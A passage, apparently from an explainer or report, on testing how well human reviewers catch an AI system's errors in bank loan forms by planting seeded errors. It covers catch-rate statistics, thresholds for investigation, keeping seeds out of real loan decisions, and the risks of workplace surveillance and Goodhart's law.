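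The overall catch rate has to weight each error type by its share of the system's real errors. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong-column errors, 80% of missing guarantees and 40% of errors that depend on the rules. The simple average of these rates is 70%. But if the three types make up 70%, 20% and 10% of real errors, respectively, reviewers catch 83% of real errors.

Three seeded errors a day add about 16 minutes of checking, roughly 1% of the total. Creating them takes more work, because someone who knows the reports has to choose a realistic error and verify the correct answer. They also raise the number of wrong figures from 20 to 23 a day, too small a change to make reviewers much more suspicious.

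### What happens when the catch rate falls?

The bank should decide in advance what result will make it act, or managers will find it too easy to explain away a bad month. One possible rule is to investigate if reviewers miss 20 or more of the month's 63 seeds. With a steady catch rate of 80%, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about one month in fifty. If the rate fell to 60%, the rule would trigger one in about nine months out of ten.

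The limit would detect a fall to 70% in only about four months out of ten. Lowering it would detect the fall more often but also cause more false alarms, the same trade-off the reviewers face. The bank can detect a smaller decline by looking at three months together, but this takes longer.

The bank can also check the daily logs for earlier signs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get faster while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers disagree with the AI less often, and whether they stop looking for more evidence when the stakes rise. None of these proves that reviewers are getting worse, since a better AI would also give them less to disagree with. But if the logs show that reviewers have stopped opening annual reports, the bank shouldn't wait until the end of the month to act.

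The response should depend on where in the process reviewers missed the seeded errors. If they didn't open the reports, they may have too many figures to check or may have come to believe that checks are pointless. If they opened the reports but missed errors that can be caught only by knowing the rules, they need to learn the rules or send such figures to someone who knows them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed seeded errors could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining, but a break won't help reviewers who don't know a rule, such as how to classify a lease.

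Until it finds the cause, the bank has a second person check the important fields before any loan goes ahead. It also rechecks those fields on recent forms, because the reviewers probably missed real errors as well as planted ones. Rechecking could take weeks of work, so the bank needs to decide beforehand who can order it.

That person shouldn't be one of the reviewers or a manager whose targets depend on the number of loans. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which others monitor many outputs together and can change the system or the way people work. The five reviewers provide real-time oversight, but someone else at the bank has to provide systemic oversight and have the power to stop the system.

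### Keeping seeds out of real decisions

A seeded error that reaches a loan decision does the harm that the review should prevent. The software should therefore store the verified figure separately and, after the reviewer submits the form, hold it back until that figure has been restored, whether or not she caught the seed. At the end of each day, the number of seeds removed must equal the number inserted. The bank also has to keep seeds out of any data it uses to train the system. If someone escalates a seed, the bank has to tell the analyst that the error was seeded before she contacts the company about it.

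The bank can also reuse old forms on which the system made a real mistake. This can't affect a live loan, and it keeps the system's original confidence score for the error, so it tests flags as well as reviewers. But a reviewer may guess that a form from two years ago is a test. This method also covers only errors that somebody found. To look for new types of error, the bank can have two experts independently check every field on a few forms each month.

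Bainbridge objected that operators will stop trusting a computer that is made to fail on purpose. The bank can reduce this risk by telling reviewers that it plants errors, though not when, and by identifying each seed afterwards so that nobody blames the system for it. It could identify the seeds at the end of the day instead of immediately, so that reviewers learn from their misses without being warned in the middle of their work. How much the timing matters is a guess, which the bank could also test.

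Mitchell and colleagues warn that data on reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer may later use to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. If reviewers' bonuses depended on catching seeded errors, reviewers would have a reason to learn what those errors look like or to warn one another about them. Their scores could then rise even if they caught no more real errors.

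Individual scores would also be unreliable. The five reviewers share three seeds a day, so each would take about five months to see 62. A reviewer sees about 13 in a month, and someone who catches nine may be as good as a colleague who catches 12. The bank can reasonably offer help to a reviewer who misses many seeds over half a year, but a monthly ranking would mostly reflect chance.
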